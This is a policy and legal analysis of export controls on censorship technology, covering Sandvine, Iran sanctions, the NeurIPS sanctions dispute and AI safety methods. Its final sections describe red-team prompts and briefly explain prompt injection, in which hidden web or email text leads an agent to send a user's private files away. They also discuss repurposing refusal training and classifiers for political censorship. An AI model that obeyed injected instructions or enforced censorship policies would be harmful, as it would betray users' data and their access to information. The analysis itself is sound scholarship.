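Access Now's *Proceed with caution* (2024) welcomed the reforms but objected that BIS was relying on promises in a month-old press release. It called for published criteria for removing companies, and a probation period with public reports and relisting for companies that failed. The objection has force because BIS gave up its strongest leverage before Sandvine had kept its most important promise. Sandvine was listed because of Egypt, but it was not due to stop serving the Egyptian government until five months after its removal.

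### Since the removal

By its own account, the company has carried out much of the programme. In January 2025 Sandvine announced that it had appointed Carol Tate, formerly Intel's chief compliance officer, as head of ethics and compliance. It renamed itself AppLogic Networks that March. In January 2026 AppLogic Networks announced that Sandvine had completed its exit from "over 20 non-democracies" on the last day of 2025. The company had also become an observer of the Global Network Initiative (GNI), a forum of companies, investors, academics and rights groups. *GNI Welcomes New Observer Member* (2025) describes observer status as a one-year opportunity to learn how the group's framework operates, so the status does not certify good conduct.

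Eleven rights groups and news outlets, several of them Egyptian, challenged this account in a joint letter in February 2026, *Addressing human rights abuses and attacks on press freedom* (CPJ, 2026). They asked for proof that the company had left Egypt and for details of any equipment still there, and noted that Egypt was blocking at least 630 websites.

That figure does not show whose equipment Egypt uses. The letter's main example, the news site Zawia3, is also weak evidence that the company broke its promise, because Egypt first blocked the site in February 2025, before the company's deadline to stop serving government customers.

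AppLogic Networks replied that neither it nor Sandvine did business or owned hardware in Egypt. This does not settle the matter either, because Egypt could still be running machines it bought earlier. Access Now had asked Sandvine in 2024 to disable the censorship functions of equipment it left behind, and AppLogic did not say in its reply that this had been done. Egypt could also have switched to another supplier.

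Sandvine reported making its first donation, to an international organisation it did not name, after committing to give 1% of annual profits or $25,000, whichever was larger. The rights groups wanted the money to reach Egyptians harmed by the blocking. Sandvine also sends the US government periodic reports on its compliance, but the groups had asked for a public account. BIS does not appear to have relisted the company. The listing changed what Sandvine sells and to whom, but there is no public evidence that it gave Egyptians access to more of the internet.

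### Iran and "sensitive technology"

Congress had earlier tried to restrict censorship technology through a 2010 sanctions act, which barred federal agencies from buying anything from companies that export "sensitive technology" to Iran. The U.S. Code's *Prohibition on procurement contracts with persons that export sensitive technology to Iran* defines the term as any hardware, software or other technology that the President determines is for use either "to restrict the free flow of unbiased information in Iran" or to "disrupt, monitor, or otherwise restrict speech of the people of Iran".

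The definition sets no technical criteria. An ordinary server could qualify if the President determined that Iran would use it specifically for censorship, and even a purpose-built blocking system needs that determination to qualify. Congress also excluded informational materials, such as publications and films, whose export the President cannot regulate under the main emergency economic powers law.

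A second act, in 2012, went further by requiring sanctions on anyone who knowingly transferred sensitive technology to Iran or Syria, or who provided services for that technology after its transfer. A separate provision, the U.S. Code's *Imposition of sanctions with respect to persons who engage in censorship*, required the President to list people who had restricted Iranians' freedom of expression since 12 June 2009, the date of Iran's disputed presidential election.

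The 2012 act also ordered the State Department to describe the technologies concerned. In guidance published in the Federal Register, the department wrote that software for blocking messages containing certain words could be sensitive "under some, but not all, circumstances". It listed "censorship-enhancement technology", designed to enforce content blocking or defeat the tools people use to get around it. Routers, phones and antivirus software were generally exempt.

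Officials would also ask whether the seller knew, or should have known, that the customer was likely to misuse the product. If the United States had already sanctioned the customer for human rights abuses, any hardware or software could count as sensitive. A seller could therefore face sanctions for supplying an ordinary laptop to one Iranian buyer, even though supplying a keyword filter to another might be acceptable.

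These provisions never became a general control on censorship technology. Congress tied the definition to speech in Iran and repeated it only for Syria, and the State Department warned that its guidance was not "automatically relevant for other contexts or conditions". Economics probably mattered too, because American companies already needed Treasury authorisation for almost any dealing with Iran or Syria, so the new penalties fell mainly on foreign firms. A similar law for Egypt would have shut American exporters out of a market still open to them.

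### The Global Online Freedom Act

Representative Christopher Smith of New Jersey proposed a broader law. Smith (2011) told a hearing that he had first introduced the Global Online Freedom Act in 2006 and that it had advanced through three House committees in 2008. At that stage, the export section provided only for a feasibility study, according to a congressional committee report.

The December 2011 version, the U.S. Congress's *HR 3605*, contained an export ban. Each year, the State Department would have named "Internet-restricting countries", whose governments were responsible for a systematic pattern of substantial restrictions on internet freedom. The Commerce Department would have kept a list of products whose "primary purpose" was to help a foreign government carry out censorship or surveillance, or that were "specifically configured" to do so. American exporters could not have sold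 listed products to government users in the named countries without a presidential waiver in the national interest. A 2013 version extended the ban to internet providers that those governments owned even in part.

The wording would have been hard to apply to a product like Sandvine's, because a standard system for managing traffic does not have censorship as its primary purpose. The system might have qualified if the seller had configured it to enforce a government's blocklist, but probably not if the customer's own engineers had added the list after delivery.

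*Promoting Global Internet Freedom* (Figliola 2012), a report by Congress's research service, set out the main objection to such legislation. Critics argued that internet equipment was neutral and that only its use could be repressive. Governments censored with the same filtering programs that caught spam and viruses. Citing Senate testimony by Mark Chandler of the equipment maker Cisco, Figliola reported that companies could not completely remove these programs without risking serious disruption to the network.

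The bill partly answered this objection by covering only products built or configured for censorship. It did not address the business that American companies risked losing if they refused the demands of repressive governments, which were also large customers. The 2011 bill attracted six cosponsors and made no major progress after October 2012, according to ProPublica's *Global Online Freedom Act of 2011*. Congress never enacted the 2013 version either. No single cause for the failure is documented, but the disputed definition and lost sales in many countries together made the bill much harder to pass than sanctions on Iran.

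### The 2023 code of conduct

The Biden administration tried to coordinate export policy with other governments. In December 2021 the United States, Australia, Denmark and Norway launched the Export Controls and Human Rights Initiative, which produced a code of conduct on 30 March 2023. Baker McKenzie (2023) reported that 24 states had endorsed the code, including Canada, Japan, Britain, France and Germany.

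The code is a voluntary two-page document with six political commitments (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2023). In the central one, signatories promise to try to control exports of dual-use goods or technologies to "end-users that could misuse them" for serious human rights violations or abuses (quoted in Gibson Dunn, *U.S. and International Partners Adopt New Code of Conduct for Export Controls*, 2023). The other five, according to the trade newsletter WTTL, are to consult companies, academics and civil society; share information about new risks; share good practice; encourage companies to check their customers; and help other states to do the same.

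None of these commitments mentions censorship. Gibson Dunn describes surveillance tools as the code's particular focus, and a government could follow the code without reviewing sales of blocking equipment. But the language is broad enough to include censorship if a government treats censorship as a serious human rights abuse. The United States took that view when it presented Sandvine's removal as part of its commitments under the initiative.

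Signatories of the export controls code held their first plenary meeting in September 2023, according to *What The Export Controls Code Means For Emerging Tech* (Burgess and Braverman, 2023). Five months later, the United States, rather than Canada, put the Ontario-based company Sandvine on a trade blacklist, although Canada had endorsed the code. Members have no power under the code to require one another to act.

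### The same equipment for other customers

BIS removed Sandvine from its list without requiring it to stop selling censorship technology, so the company can again buy American components for inspection equipment that can block and redirect traffic. The official reasons for the removal concerned Sandvine's markets, its management and how it would watch for misuse. In practice, American officials treated the equipment as acceptable for a Canadian internet provider but not for the Egyptian government. The same approach would allow them to restrict sales of an AI content filter to a censor without restricting the filter itself.

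AppLogic Networks has also changed the product. Its systems obscure subscribers' identities unless the customer buys a further licence. Where possible, they also mark redirected traffic so that outsiders can recognise the product and identify its operator. These markings do not prevent attacks, but they could make them easier to trace for researchers such as Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group that had documented abuses of Sandvine's equipment.

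Judging customers by their country's political system is simple but imprecise. Rand Hammoud of Access Now objected that people can misuse technology anywhere and asked what would stop Sandvine's customers in democracies from misusing it. The rule also excludes harmless buyers. A private phone company in a non-democratic country may have used the equipment only to manage congestion and block viruses, but it lost its supplier just as the government's censors did. Sandvine acknowledged that its withdrawal could be disruptive and promised to keep its customers' subscribers online as it left.

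## When US restrictions reached research institutes and conferences

BIS removed Sandvine from the Entity List after the company changed whom it sold to. The list also names universities, laboratories and companies whose staff write and review scientific papers. A listing's effect on their research depends partly on how journals, conferences and foreign colleagues interpret it. In 2019 and again in 2026, American organisers interpreted US restrictions too broadly and reversed their decisions within days. None of these restrictions rested mainly on human rights, but the Entity List works much the same way whether BIS cites Iran, the Chinese military or, as with SenseTime, repression in Xinjiang.

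### What each list forbids

The Entity List restricts only the sending of items subject to the EAR, so Americans may otherwise generally work with a listed organisation. The SDN list, which the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) maintains, forbids almost all dealings, including services. Americans must also freeze the property of anyone on it.

OFAC also maintains the list of Chinese military-industrial companies, to which the Treasury added SenseTime in 2021. But this list only bars Americans from trading those companies' securities.

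| List | What it restricts | Effect on a paper by a listed organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List (BIS) | Sending items subject to the EAR without a licence | A journal can review and publish it |
| SDN list (OFAC) | Almost all dealings, including services | Anyone can read it once it is public, but reviewing or editing it may be a forbidden service |
| Chinese military-industrial companies (OFAC) | Trading in the companies' securities | None |

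Entity List and SDN restrictions largely do not cover published information, because the EAR exclude it and the emergency powers law behind most SDN sanctions protects trade in informational materials. An American can therefore download and cite a paper from a blocked institute. The law is less clear about preparing a manuscript for publication.

The EAR restrict what Americans send to a listed organisation, but not what they receive from it. An American journal therefore exports nothing when it receives a manuscript from a listed company's engineer. An export question arises when the journal sends that engineer someone else's manuscript to review.

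### Huawei reviewers at the IEEE

In May 2019 BIS put the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei on the Entity List, citing alleged breaches of American sanctions on Iran. Later that month the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), an American professional society that publishes many of the leading journals in electronics and computing, told its editors not to use Huawei employees as reviewers or editors. Huawei staff could remain members, attend meetings and submit their own papers, but they could not see other people's manuscripts until the IEEE had accepted them for publication.

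The IEEE reasoned that an unpublished manuscript might contain controlled technology. If an editor in New Jersey emailed a new antenna design to a Huawei reviewer in Shenzhen, the editor might be exporting technology to a listed company without a licence. The risk disappeared once the journal had accepted the paper, because the design was then going to be published.

The exclusion for published information already dealt with most such cases, because it covers manuscripts sent to reviewers with the intention of publishing them, as nearly all journal submissions are. The remaining risk was narrow, since it arose only if an author attached proprietary code for the reviewers to check while planning to keep it secret. The IEEE could have withheld such attachments from Huawei reviewers and still let them review papers.

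The IEEE lifted the ban on 2 June, a few days after it became public. *China tech groups call for boycott of top AI conference* (2026), an AFP report in The Star, attributes the reversal to strong opposition from Chinese academics, but the IEEE credited a clarification from the Commerce Department. According to *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* (2026), an unsigned analysis, the department explained that peer review was not a service that the EAR controlled. Both accounts can be true, since the protests gave the IEEE a reason to seek an answer quickly and the department's reply removed the legal risk.

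The question of how the restrictions applied to technical standards work took longer to resolve. Engineers from competing companies meet in standards bodies to agree how phones and networks should work together, and they often explain unpublished designs to one another. If Huawei took part, an American engineer who did this might be releasing technology to a company on the Entity List. Some American companies told their engineers to hold back, which risked giving Huawei more influence over the standards.

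In June 2020 BIS allowed companies to share unlisted and some lightly controlled technology with Huawei for standards work without a licence. In 2022 it extended the permission to other listed organisations and to software, and in 2024 it adopted the broader exclusion for standards work now in the EAR. The reviewers' problem needed only a clarification, because the regulations already exempted manuscripts meant for publication. Proprietary designs shared for standards work had no equally clear exemption, so BIS had to write one, and American companies waited more than a year for it.

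### The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence

On 25 March 2025 BIS listed 80 organisations, including the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), which does research for its own sake. BAAI, founded in 2018, develops AI models and runs one of China's main AI conferences.

In *Commerce Further Restricts China's Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Computing Capabilities* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) accused a group of 12 organisations of developing advanced AI, supercomputers and AI chips for Chinese users with close ties to the country's military-industrial complex. BIS gave that one reason for the whole group. As with the Xinjiang listings, it did not have to prove a past offence.

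BAAI called the decision a mistake and demanded that Washington revoke it. Chen, in *Beijing research lab says inclusion on export control list undermines global AI cooperation*, quotes the academy describing itself as a "non-governmental, non-profit research institution" that makes its results openly available. Cheng (2025), in *Beijing AI academy slams inclusion on US Entity List*, reports that it also pointed to its part in international dialogues on AI safety. It had released about 200 models and nearly 100 datasets, and users had downloaded the models more than 600 million times.

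The reply does not answer the accusation. BIS objected to whom the listed organisations developed technology for, and a laboratory can publish most of its work while doing other work for the military. Armies can also use open models. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) classes the academy as a state-backed laboratory, which casts doubt on its independence from the government. But BIS has not published evidence that would let outsiders check its claim.

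In March 2024 the academy helped host a Beijing meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series that brings together Chinese and Western scientists. The participants agreed on several "red lines", including that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval.

In February 2025, six weeks before the listing, BAAI became a founding member of the China AI Safety & Development Association. The association presents itself as China's counterpart to other governments' AI safety institutes. According to Concordia AI, the other founders include Tsinghua University, Peking University, the Shanghai AI Lab and a research institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

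The Wire China expected the listing to make it harder for countries to work together on AI's risks. Its legal effect on such work is fairly narrow. American researchers can still meet the academy's staff, discuss published methods, use its models and give it their own published tests. They would need a licence to send it a collection of prompts that break a model's safeguards if they meant to keep the collection secret.

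That restriction could affect the whole association. BIS has not listed Tsinghua University, so an American laboratory could ordinarily send Tsinghua the same prompts without a licence. But it would need a licence if it knew that Tsinghua would pass them to BAAI for a joint test. The laboratory would have to ask who in the association would receive the prompts, or not send them.

Little is publicly known about which contacts stopped. No joint safety project appears to have ended publicly because of the listing, though scientists rarely announce projects they decided not to start. Some contact clearly continued. The academy held its annual conference in June 2025, and the Canadian AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, a prominent voice on the risks of advanced AI, spoke there. The safety dialogues met again in July, in Shanghai. Both were mostly exchanges of ideas that participants were willing to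 make public, which the EAR do not restrict. Confidential testing, which the listing does restrict, would have left few public records even before 2025.

Some accounts made the listing sound broader than it was. Chen reported that American companies could no longer supply "products or services" to listed organisations without approval. BIS says its authority covers commodities, software and technology, and specific activities of US persons. A researcher relying on Chen's description might think that advising BAAI on a published safety test required a licence.

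### The NeurIPS handbook

The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) is one of the most important annual meetings in AI research. A non-profit foundation in California runs it. On 23 March 2026 the foundation published that year's conference handbook, which contained a new section on sanctions.

The handbook said that US law prohibited the foundation from providing services, including peer review, editing and publishing, to people representing sanctioned institutions. The organisers were therefore "unable to accept or publish submissions from these institutions". The handbook linked to OFAC's sanctions search tool.

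The tool searches several lists at once. It finds organisations on the SDN list, but also companies such as Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC, which OFAC has placed only on its list of Chinese military-industrial companies. That listing bars American investors from buying the companies' shares, but it does not forbid Americans from reviewing their papers. The handbook nevertheless treated it as a ban on publishing their research.

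Reports differed on how many institutions the policy covered. Tang (2026), in *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization*, gave a figure of about 873 Chinese entities but attributed it to the SDN list. The Wire China wrote that the database included dozens of Chinese organisations, including the AI companies Megvii and CloudWalk. If Tang's figure describes the SDN list, it is a poor measure of the mistake, because the policy still excludes everyone on that list.

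Reports also disagreed about which lists the tool searched. According to WIRED's *AI Research Is Getting Harder to Separate From Geopolitics*, they included BIS's Entity List. The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* identifies the tool as OFAC's, which covers the Treasury's lists but not Commerce Department lists such as the Entity List. The difference matters for universities such as Beihang and the Harbin Institute of Technology, which are both on the Entity List and which AFP named among the sanctioned institutions. A researcher at Harbin who read the coverage could reasonably have believed that NeurIPS had banned the university, even if its name did not appear in the tool.

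A machine-written summary attached to Caixin's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026) added to the confusion. It described Huawei, SenseTime, Megvii, Hikvision and SMIC as being on the SDN list, which would have made the ban on their papers look legally required.

### The boycott and the apology

The China Computer Federation, a professional society, responded on 25 March by urging Chinese computer scientists not to submit papers to NeurIPS or review for it. *中国科协、中国计算机学会发布声明!* (詹, 2026) also reported that the federation threatened to remove NeurIPS from its catalogue of recommended conferences unless the organisers corrected the policy.

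The China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the country's largest federation of scientists and engineers, condemned the policy on 26 March. The next day it stopped accepting applications to fund travel to the conference. It also announced that papers accepted there in 2026 would not count as representative work in applications for its programmes. Reuters reported that CAST would still recognise a paper's academic influence if a Chinese scholarly society had evaluated it.

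Researchers outside China objected too. WIRED reported that at least six scholars publicly declined to serve as area chairs, who oversee reviews of a group of papers. Nan Jiang of the University of Illinois, who had served every year since 2020, asked why NeurIPS was the only major machine-learning conference to adopt such a policy. Tan Zhi Xuan of the National University of Singapore refused to review, though she had no connection to any listed institution.

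NeurIPS could not easily ignore this. Roughly half the papers at the 2025 conference came from researchers with a Chinese academic background, by The Economist's count, and Tsinghua University appeared on 390 of them, more than any other institution. *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* points out that the conference also relied on more than 20,000 reviewers in 2025. The organisers could make up for fewer submissions by accepting a larger share, but they could not quickly replace experienced reviewers.

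On 27 March the organisers apologised and narrowed the policy. NeurIPS (2026) explained that the handbook had linked to a tool covering far more restrictions than the foundation had to follow, and blamed a miscommunication with its lawyers. It denied intending to restrict participation beyond its legal obligations. Baptista reported for Reuters that earlier NeurIPS restrictions had applied only to the SDN list, so the correction restored the conference's previous policy.

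The corrected policy, NeurIPS's *Institutional Eligibility*, names the SDN list and says NeurIPS will consider submissions from organisations that are not on it. It still wrongly places OFAC in the State Department instead of the Treasury. It also excludes anyone whom the organisers reasonably believe "represents or is affiliated with" a blocked person, which may be broader than the law requires. OFAC's rule automatically blocks organisations that are at least half owned by blocked persons, while "affiliated" could cover much looser connections, such as a visiting post.

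### Whether peer review is a service

Even the narrower policy rests on an unsettled reading of the law. *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* found no court decision on whether reviewing a blocked person's paper counts as a prohibited service. The closest precedent it found is a 2024 settlement over public conferences. In that settlement, OFAC accepted that letting blocked people speak was not a prohibited service under certain conditions, such as the event involving no financial transactions or technical assistance. Peer review involves more than letting someone speak, because the reviewers suggest improvements and the author revises the work.

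The exemption for informational materials also leaves the question open, because it protects a finished paper, while OFAC has often treated help in producing one differently. It once ruled that American journals needed permission to edit papers from countries under embargo. It reversed that ruling in 2004, which allowed the IEEE's journals to go on reviewing and copyediting papers from Iran, Iraq, Cuba, Libya and Sudan, according to The Transmitter. But the reversal concerned authors in embargoed countries, and a blocked institute has a different legal status from an ordinary university in Tehran.

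NeurIPS therefore had a reason, though an uncertain one, to exclude organisations on the SDN list. It could ask OFAC for a licence or guidance. Yasser Roudi, an Iranian-born professor at King's College London, told The Transmitter that the handbook should have stated whether the organisers had tried to get an exemption. The IEEE's 2019 solution was more secure because the government had confirmed it. The NeurIPS correction depends on the foundation's own legal interpretation, which its lawyers could change.

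Roudi and Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, favoured moving conferences out of the United States. Changing the venue alone would not help. NeurIPS had already chosen Sydney for its main 2026 meeting but was still subject to US law because its foundation was American. Moving the foundation abroad would free the organisation from that law, but American reviewers would still have to obey sanctions.

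### Submissions and attendance in 2026

The apology did not end the boycott. In April CAST was still refusing to count papers from the 2026 conference, according to The Wire China. A Chinese scientist and former area chair said many colleagues had decided not to submit because they feared a NeurIPS paper would look "politically incorrect" and damage their careers. CAST and other national bodies had also asked the organisers of Chinese AI conferences how those conferences could become more competitive.

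The available figures do not show a collapse in interest. NeurIPS (2026) received 477 workshop proposals, significantly more than the year before, and accepted 102. Its smaller track for position papers, which argue for a view instead of reporting new results, drew 969 submissions. Neither figure measures how many Chinese researchers stayed away, and growth elsewhere could have hidden their absence.

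NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports that the main track had 21,575 valid submissions in 2025 and accepted 5,290. The organisers do not appear to have published an equivalent total for 2026 or a breakdown by country. Attendance is not yet known because the conference opens on 6 December. Some Chinese researchers remained involved, and the organising committee includes people from Peking University and the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group.

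### How caution widens a control

An organiser who wrongly rejects a paper because of sanctions usually breaks no law, but OFAC can impose a civil penalty on an organiser who wrongly provides a service to a blocked person, even if nobody knew about the violation. Excess caution mostly harms the author, so a lawyer who advises only the organiser has good reason to recommend the broader rule.

Screening tools make that choice easier. Checking a name takes seconds, but working out what a particular list forbids takes legal knowledge. NeurIPS treated a search result that should have raised a question about securities as grounds for rejecting research. Each further step can widen the restriction. A conference that rejects every paper with an author at Megvii also rejects the work of that author's coauthors at unlisted universities.

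The IEEE and NeurIPS corrected their mistakes because they had announced them to large communities that could organise a boycott. Smaller decisions attract less scrutiny. MIT ended its iFlytek collaboration without giving a reason, and security researchers censored themselves over intrusion software controls that the United States had not yet adopted.

Individual scientists also avoid contacts that the law allows. Mengye Ren of New York University, communications chair for NeurIPS in 2025, told The Wire China that people worried about whether they should even give a talk at a Chinese university. A computer science professor at a leading American public university, who asked not to be named, was very careful about dealings with Chinese counterparts even though his research was public. "Everyone tends to overreact in order to be on the safe side," he said.

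The amount of research lost to these restrictions is hard to measure. Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney analysed 1.4 million publications and found that AI partnerships between China and the United States peaked in 2019, the year BIS listed Huawei and the Xinjiang companies. But American scientists also blame the decline on visa restrictions and the China Initiative, a Justice Department programme against economic espionage that mainly targeted scholars of Chinese heritage. Some collaboration has continued. WIRED's *The US and China Are Collaborating More Closely on AI Than You Think* found that 141 of the 5,290 papers at NeurIPS 2025, about 3%, had authors at both American and Chinese institutions.

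Those papers leave a public record, unlike a researcher's decision not to send a draft to Beijing or a laboratory's decision to decline an invitation on a university lawyer's advice. Nobody can appeal against such decisions, and a clarification from BIS or OFAC may never reach the people who made them.

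## Whether existing rules could cover AI moderation and safety techniques

The IEEE and NeurIPS had to decide whether reviewing a paper counted as a restricted transfer. Laboratories that share safety methods with foreign colleagues face a similar question, and some of those methods would help a censor. In *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, Ball and Hackemann (2026) argue that the techniques for aligning AI models with human intentions are dual-use technologies. They believe governments and companies already use them for censorship and manipulation.

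Export law covers few AI moderation and safety techniques. American controls on AI software are narrow, as Cremean notes, and neither the Wassenaar control list nor the EU's has an entry for refusal training or content filtering. Most transfers of safety methods therefore need a licence only if the recipient is restricted or the transfer includes other, controlled information.

### How safety methods can censor

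Developers can control what a model tells its users at three stages. Ball and Hackemann compare what each stage requires of the person in control.

| Stage | Access needed | Computing power | Expertise | Effect on the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering training data | The whole training process | Very high | High | Fundamental |
| Preference training | The model's weights | Moderate to high | Moderate to high | Persistent |
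| Run-time control | The running system | Negligible to moderate | Low to moderate | Superficial |

Developers filter the large collection of text they use to train a language model. Simple filters block listed websites or count obscene words on a page. More complex ones use a classifier, a model trained to separate wanted pages from unwanted ones. A censor could add a banned party's name to the word list, or train the classifier to remove a point of view that no keyword would catch. The finished model cannot repeat facts missing from that text unless later training or the user's prompt supplies them.

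Only well-resourced organisations can retrain a model in this way. Ball and Hackemann cite a 2024 Financial Times report that Chinese AI companies filter out "problematic" information and compile forbidden keywords. Censorship can also spread through training data, even when no one transfers a safety method. Some Western models give censored answers when users write in Simplified Chinese, because the Chinese government has heavily influenced the text available for training.

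In the most common version of preference training, reviewers compare a model's answers and choose the ones they prefer. A second model, called the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and the developer adjusts the main model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If reviewers prefer a refusal whenever someone asks about nerve agents, the main model learns to refuse. A censor can obtain refusals on political topics the same way, by choosing sympathetic reviewers and telling them what to prefer.

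Some developers replace many of these human choices with written rules. In Constitutional AI, a method from the American company Anthropic, a model criticises and revises its own answers using a set of principles. OpenAI's "deliberative alignment" trains a model to reason about a written policy before it answers. These methods make it easier to change what the model refuses, because the developer can edit the rules without collecting new human preferences. The changes persist in the model's weights, but users can sometimes get around them with carefully written prompts, and anyone with the weights can train them away.

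China's internet regulator reportedly tests for such refusals. According to a 2024 account that Ball and Hackemann cite, it requires companies to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 questions to check whether a model's answers are "safe", and 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that the model must refuse. About half of those prompts concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. A Western laboratory uses much the same procedure to measure how often its model refuses questions about weapons.

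Run-time controls do not change the model's weights. A chatbot's operator can add hidden instructions to every conversation, which takes no special expertise, or use a safety classifier to check messages before or after the model answers. Financial Times journalists saw the Chinese model Yi-large write an answer critical of President Xi Jinping, then saw a refusal replace it. Ball and Hackemann infer that a filter had reacted to the finished answer.

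A safety classifier that reads its policy as ordinary text shows how little a censor may need to change. Suppose one operator gives the classifier a policy against instructions for making or using weapons. A second operator gives the same classifier a policy against criticism of the head of state or the ruling party. The classifier should label three messages as follows:

| Message | Weapons policy | Political policy |
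|---|---|---|
| "How could I make a nerve agent at home?" | Disallowed | Allowed |
| "Why did the president's housing plan fail?" | Allowed | Disallowed |
| "When did the chemical weapons treaty take effect?" | Allowed | Allowed |

Both operators use the same weights and code, so an export official who inspected the software would find no difference. The classifier might make more mistakes with the political policy if its developer had trained it mainly on dangerous requests, but the second operator could reduce those mistakes by adding examples.

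Ball and Hackemann make a strong case that the methods can serve either purpose. Their evidence of actual censorship comes largely from press reports and tests of finished chatbots, and they do not trace any of that censorship to a method that a particular Western laboratory supplied. They define clear misuse as alignment that violates internationally recognised human rights, or that serves a few powerful actors at the expense of users. Whether a system meets that definition depends on who runs it and what policy they choose, but a control list that describes software by its functions does not cover either of these.

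### Five transfers under the existing rules

The table shows how the American, Wassenaar and EU rules apply to five kinds of transfer, assuming the sender has no reason to expect a military use or one involving weapons of mass destruction.

| Transfer | Possible trigger | Main exclusion or gap | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published alignment paper | None | Published or public-domain information | No licence |
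| Openly released safety classifier | None | Published software, if anyone may pass it on | No licence |
| Unpublished red-team prompts | US: a listed recipient, or controlled know-how in the prompts. Wassenaar and EU: controlled know-how | US: a plan to publish, in some cases | Licence for a recipient on the Entity List, otherwise usually none |
| Paid advice to a listed firm on refusals | US: unpublished technology, or a firm on the SDN list | US: advice based on public knowledge. EU: no human rights control on assistance | Depends on what the adviser passes on and which list names the firm |
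| System that flags individual users | US: a listed buyer. EU: covert surveillance linked to repression | EU: products designed mainly for another purpose | US licence for a listed buyer, and an EU licence in a few cases |

A published alignment paper is the simplest case. An American researcher can post a paper on how to train reliable refusals even if engineers at SenseTime are sure to read it. The paper is outside the EAR, so SenseTime's Entity List entry does not affect it. The exemption for informational materials in Treasury sanctions has a similar effect.

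No entry on the Wassenaar or EU lists covers the method, and if one did, the exemption for public-domain technology would apply. The EU's Article 5 has no such exemption, but it would not cover the paper either, because a general explanation of refusal training is not specially designed for watching people.

An openly released safety classifier also needs no licence if anyone can download it and pass it on. A police ministry could then obtain it and write a policy instructing it to flag political content. If the developer approves each user or forbids them to share the files, the classifier no longer counts as published. An American developer would then need a licence to send it to an organisation whose Entity List entry covers everything subject to the EAR.

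A customised version can also lose the exclusion. If SenseTime asked the developer to retrain the public classifier on SenseTime's examples and send back the new weights privately, the developer would need a licence. The developer would not need one merely because SenseTime downloaded the public version and retrained it itself.

The developer could instead keep the classifier on its own servers, let customers send it messages and return only the labels. BIS has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside the EAR, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. An American company could therefore argue that it exports nothing when it moderates messages for a company on the Entity List. This argument would fail if the customer were on the SDN list, because sanctions on blocked persons cover services.

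### Unpublished prompts and paid advice

Red-team prompts are messages that testers write to make a model break its rules. A secret collection of them is normally EAR99, so sending it usually requires a licence only if the recipient is on the Entity List. Even then, an American laboratory may not need one if it sends the collection to a co-author or reviewer with the intention of publishing it.

The Wassenaar definition of "intrusion software" probably does not cover a prompt that gets a chatbot to give a forbidden recipe, although such a prompt resembles an exploit because it gets around the model's safeguards. The definition covers software, and a prompt in ordinary English is not normally a program. Its examples of "protective countermeasures" are features that protect a device, such as sandboxing, whereas refusal training limits what a model will write.

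Prompt injection is a harder case. An attacker hides instructions in a web page or email so that an AI agent reading it will, for example, send its user's private files to a stranger. Because such an attack can defeat security measures and extract data, a regulator could argue that a program for generating these attacks is specially designed to generate intrusion software, even if the hidden text alone is not. No regulator appears to have decided the question. If the entries did apply, the 2017 exemption would still let a tester explain the attack to the company responsible for fixing the agent.

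The EU's dual-use regulation has no list of named buyers like the US Entity List, and ordinary red-team prompts do not collect information about anyone. A French laboratory could therefore send them to a Chinese police institute without a licence under Article 5. Both EU and US licensing requirements could change if the collection included the model's replies and one of them explained how to build a reliable exploit. That reply could be controlled technology whether a person or a model wrote it.

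Paid advice is harder to classify because it can mix public and private knowledge. Suppose iFlytek, which is on the Entity List, hired an American consultant to make its chatbot refuse forbidden requests more reliably. The consultant could explain published methods of preference training without a licence, since payment does not make public knowledge a controlled item. The consultant would need a licence to give iFlytek a former employer's secret training recipe.

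Advice that the consultant works out for the client falls between these cases. A confidential document setting out a new training procedure for iFlytek's model could be unpublished technology, even if every idea in it came from public papers. A suggestion to test more prompts hardly counts as information necessary for development. The regulations do not draw a precise line between the two, so a careful consultant might turn down the whole job.

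If Chinese regulators test chatbots' refusals as reported, advice on refusals would be hard to limit to harmless purposes. A general method for making refusals more reliable would help a chatbot reject both questions about weapons and criticism of the Communist Party. Under the Entity List, an unpublished method for refusing bomb-making requests would also need the same licence as one for refusing political questions.

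If the Treasury placed iFlytek on the SDN list, the consultant would generally need the Treasury's permission to give the company any paid advice. The EU's dual-use regulation would not require a licence for the advice, even if the consultant knew that the client wanted to suppress dissent, because its controls on technical assistance do not cover repression. Wassenaar's list would not apply because it controls technology only for the items it describes.

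### Systems that flag users

Most moderation tools fall outside the EU's definition of cyber-surveillance items because they act on content rather than monitor people. A training-data filter sorts documents before the model has any users. Refusal training changes the model's answers, and an ordinary safety classifier labels a message without needing to know who wrote it. These methods can censor secretly, since users may never learn that a fact is missing, but withholding information from people does not meet the EU definition, which requires gathering information about them.

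A system that flags individual users comes much closer to meeting the definition. An AI company might use one to find customers who repeatedly seek help with weapons or fraud. The system scores each conversation, adds up an account's scores over several weeks and sends a reviewer the customer's name, recent messages and location. It meets two parts of the definition because it analyses data from an information system to assess living people.

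Whether the surveillance is covert depends partly on what users know. A clear notice that the company checks conversations for misuse would make the system harder to call covert. That notice might not be enough if the company secretly passed the reports to a political police force. The EU guidelines' reasoning about cameras, whose recordings can be used for a purpose passers-by do not expect, could also apply to chatbot logs.

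The remaining part of the definition is the hardest to meet. The product must be "specially designed" for covert surveillance, meaning that this was its main purpose. A standard system for finding fraudsters resembles the network security products that the guidelines exclude. A version built to find people who ask about banned protests, rank them by political loyalty and report them to the police would probably qualify. Even then, the exporter would need a licence only if one of the triggers in Article 5 connected the sale with repression or serious human rights violations.

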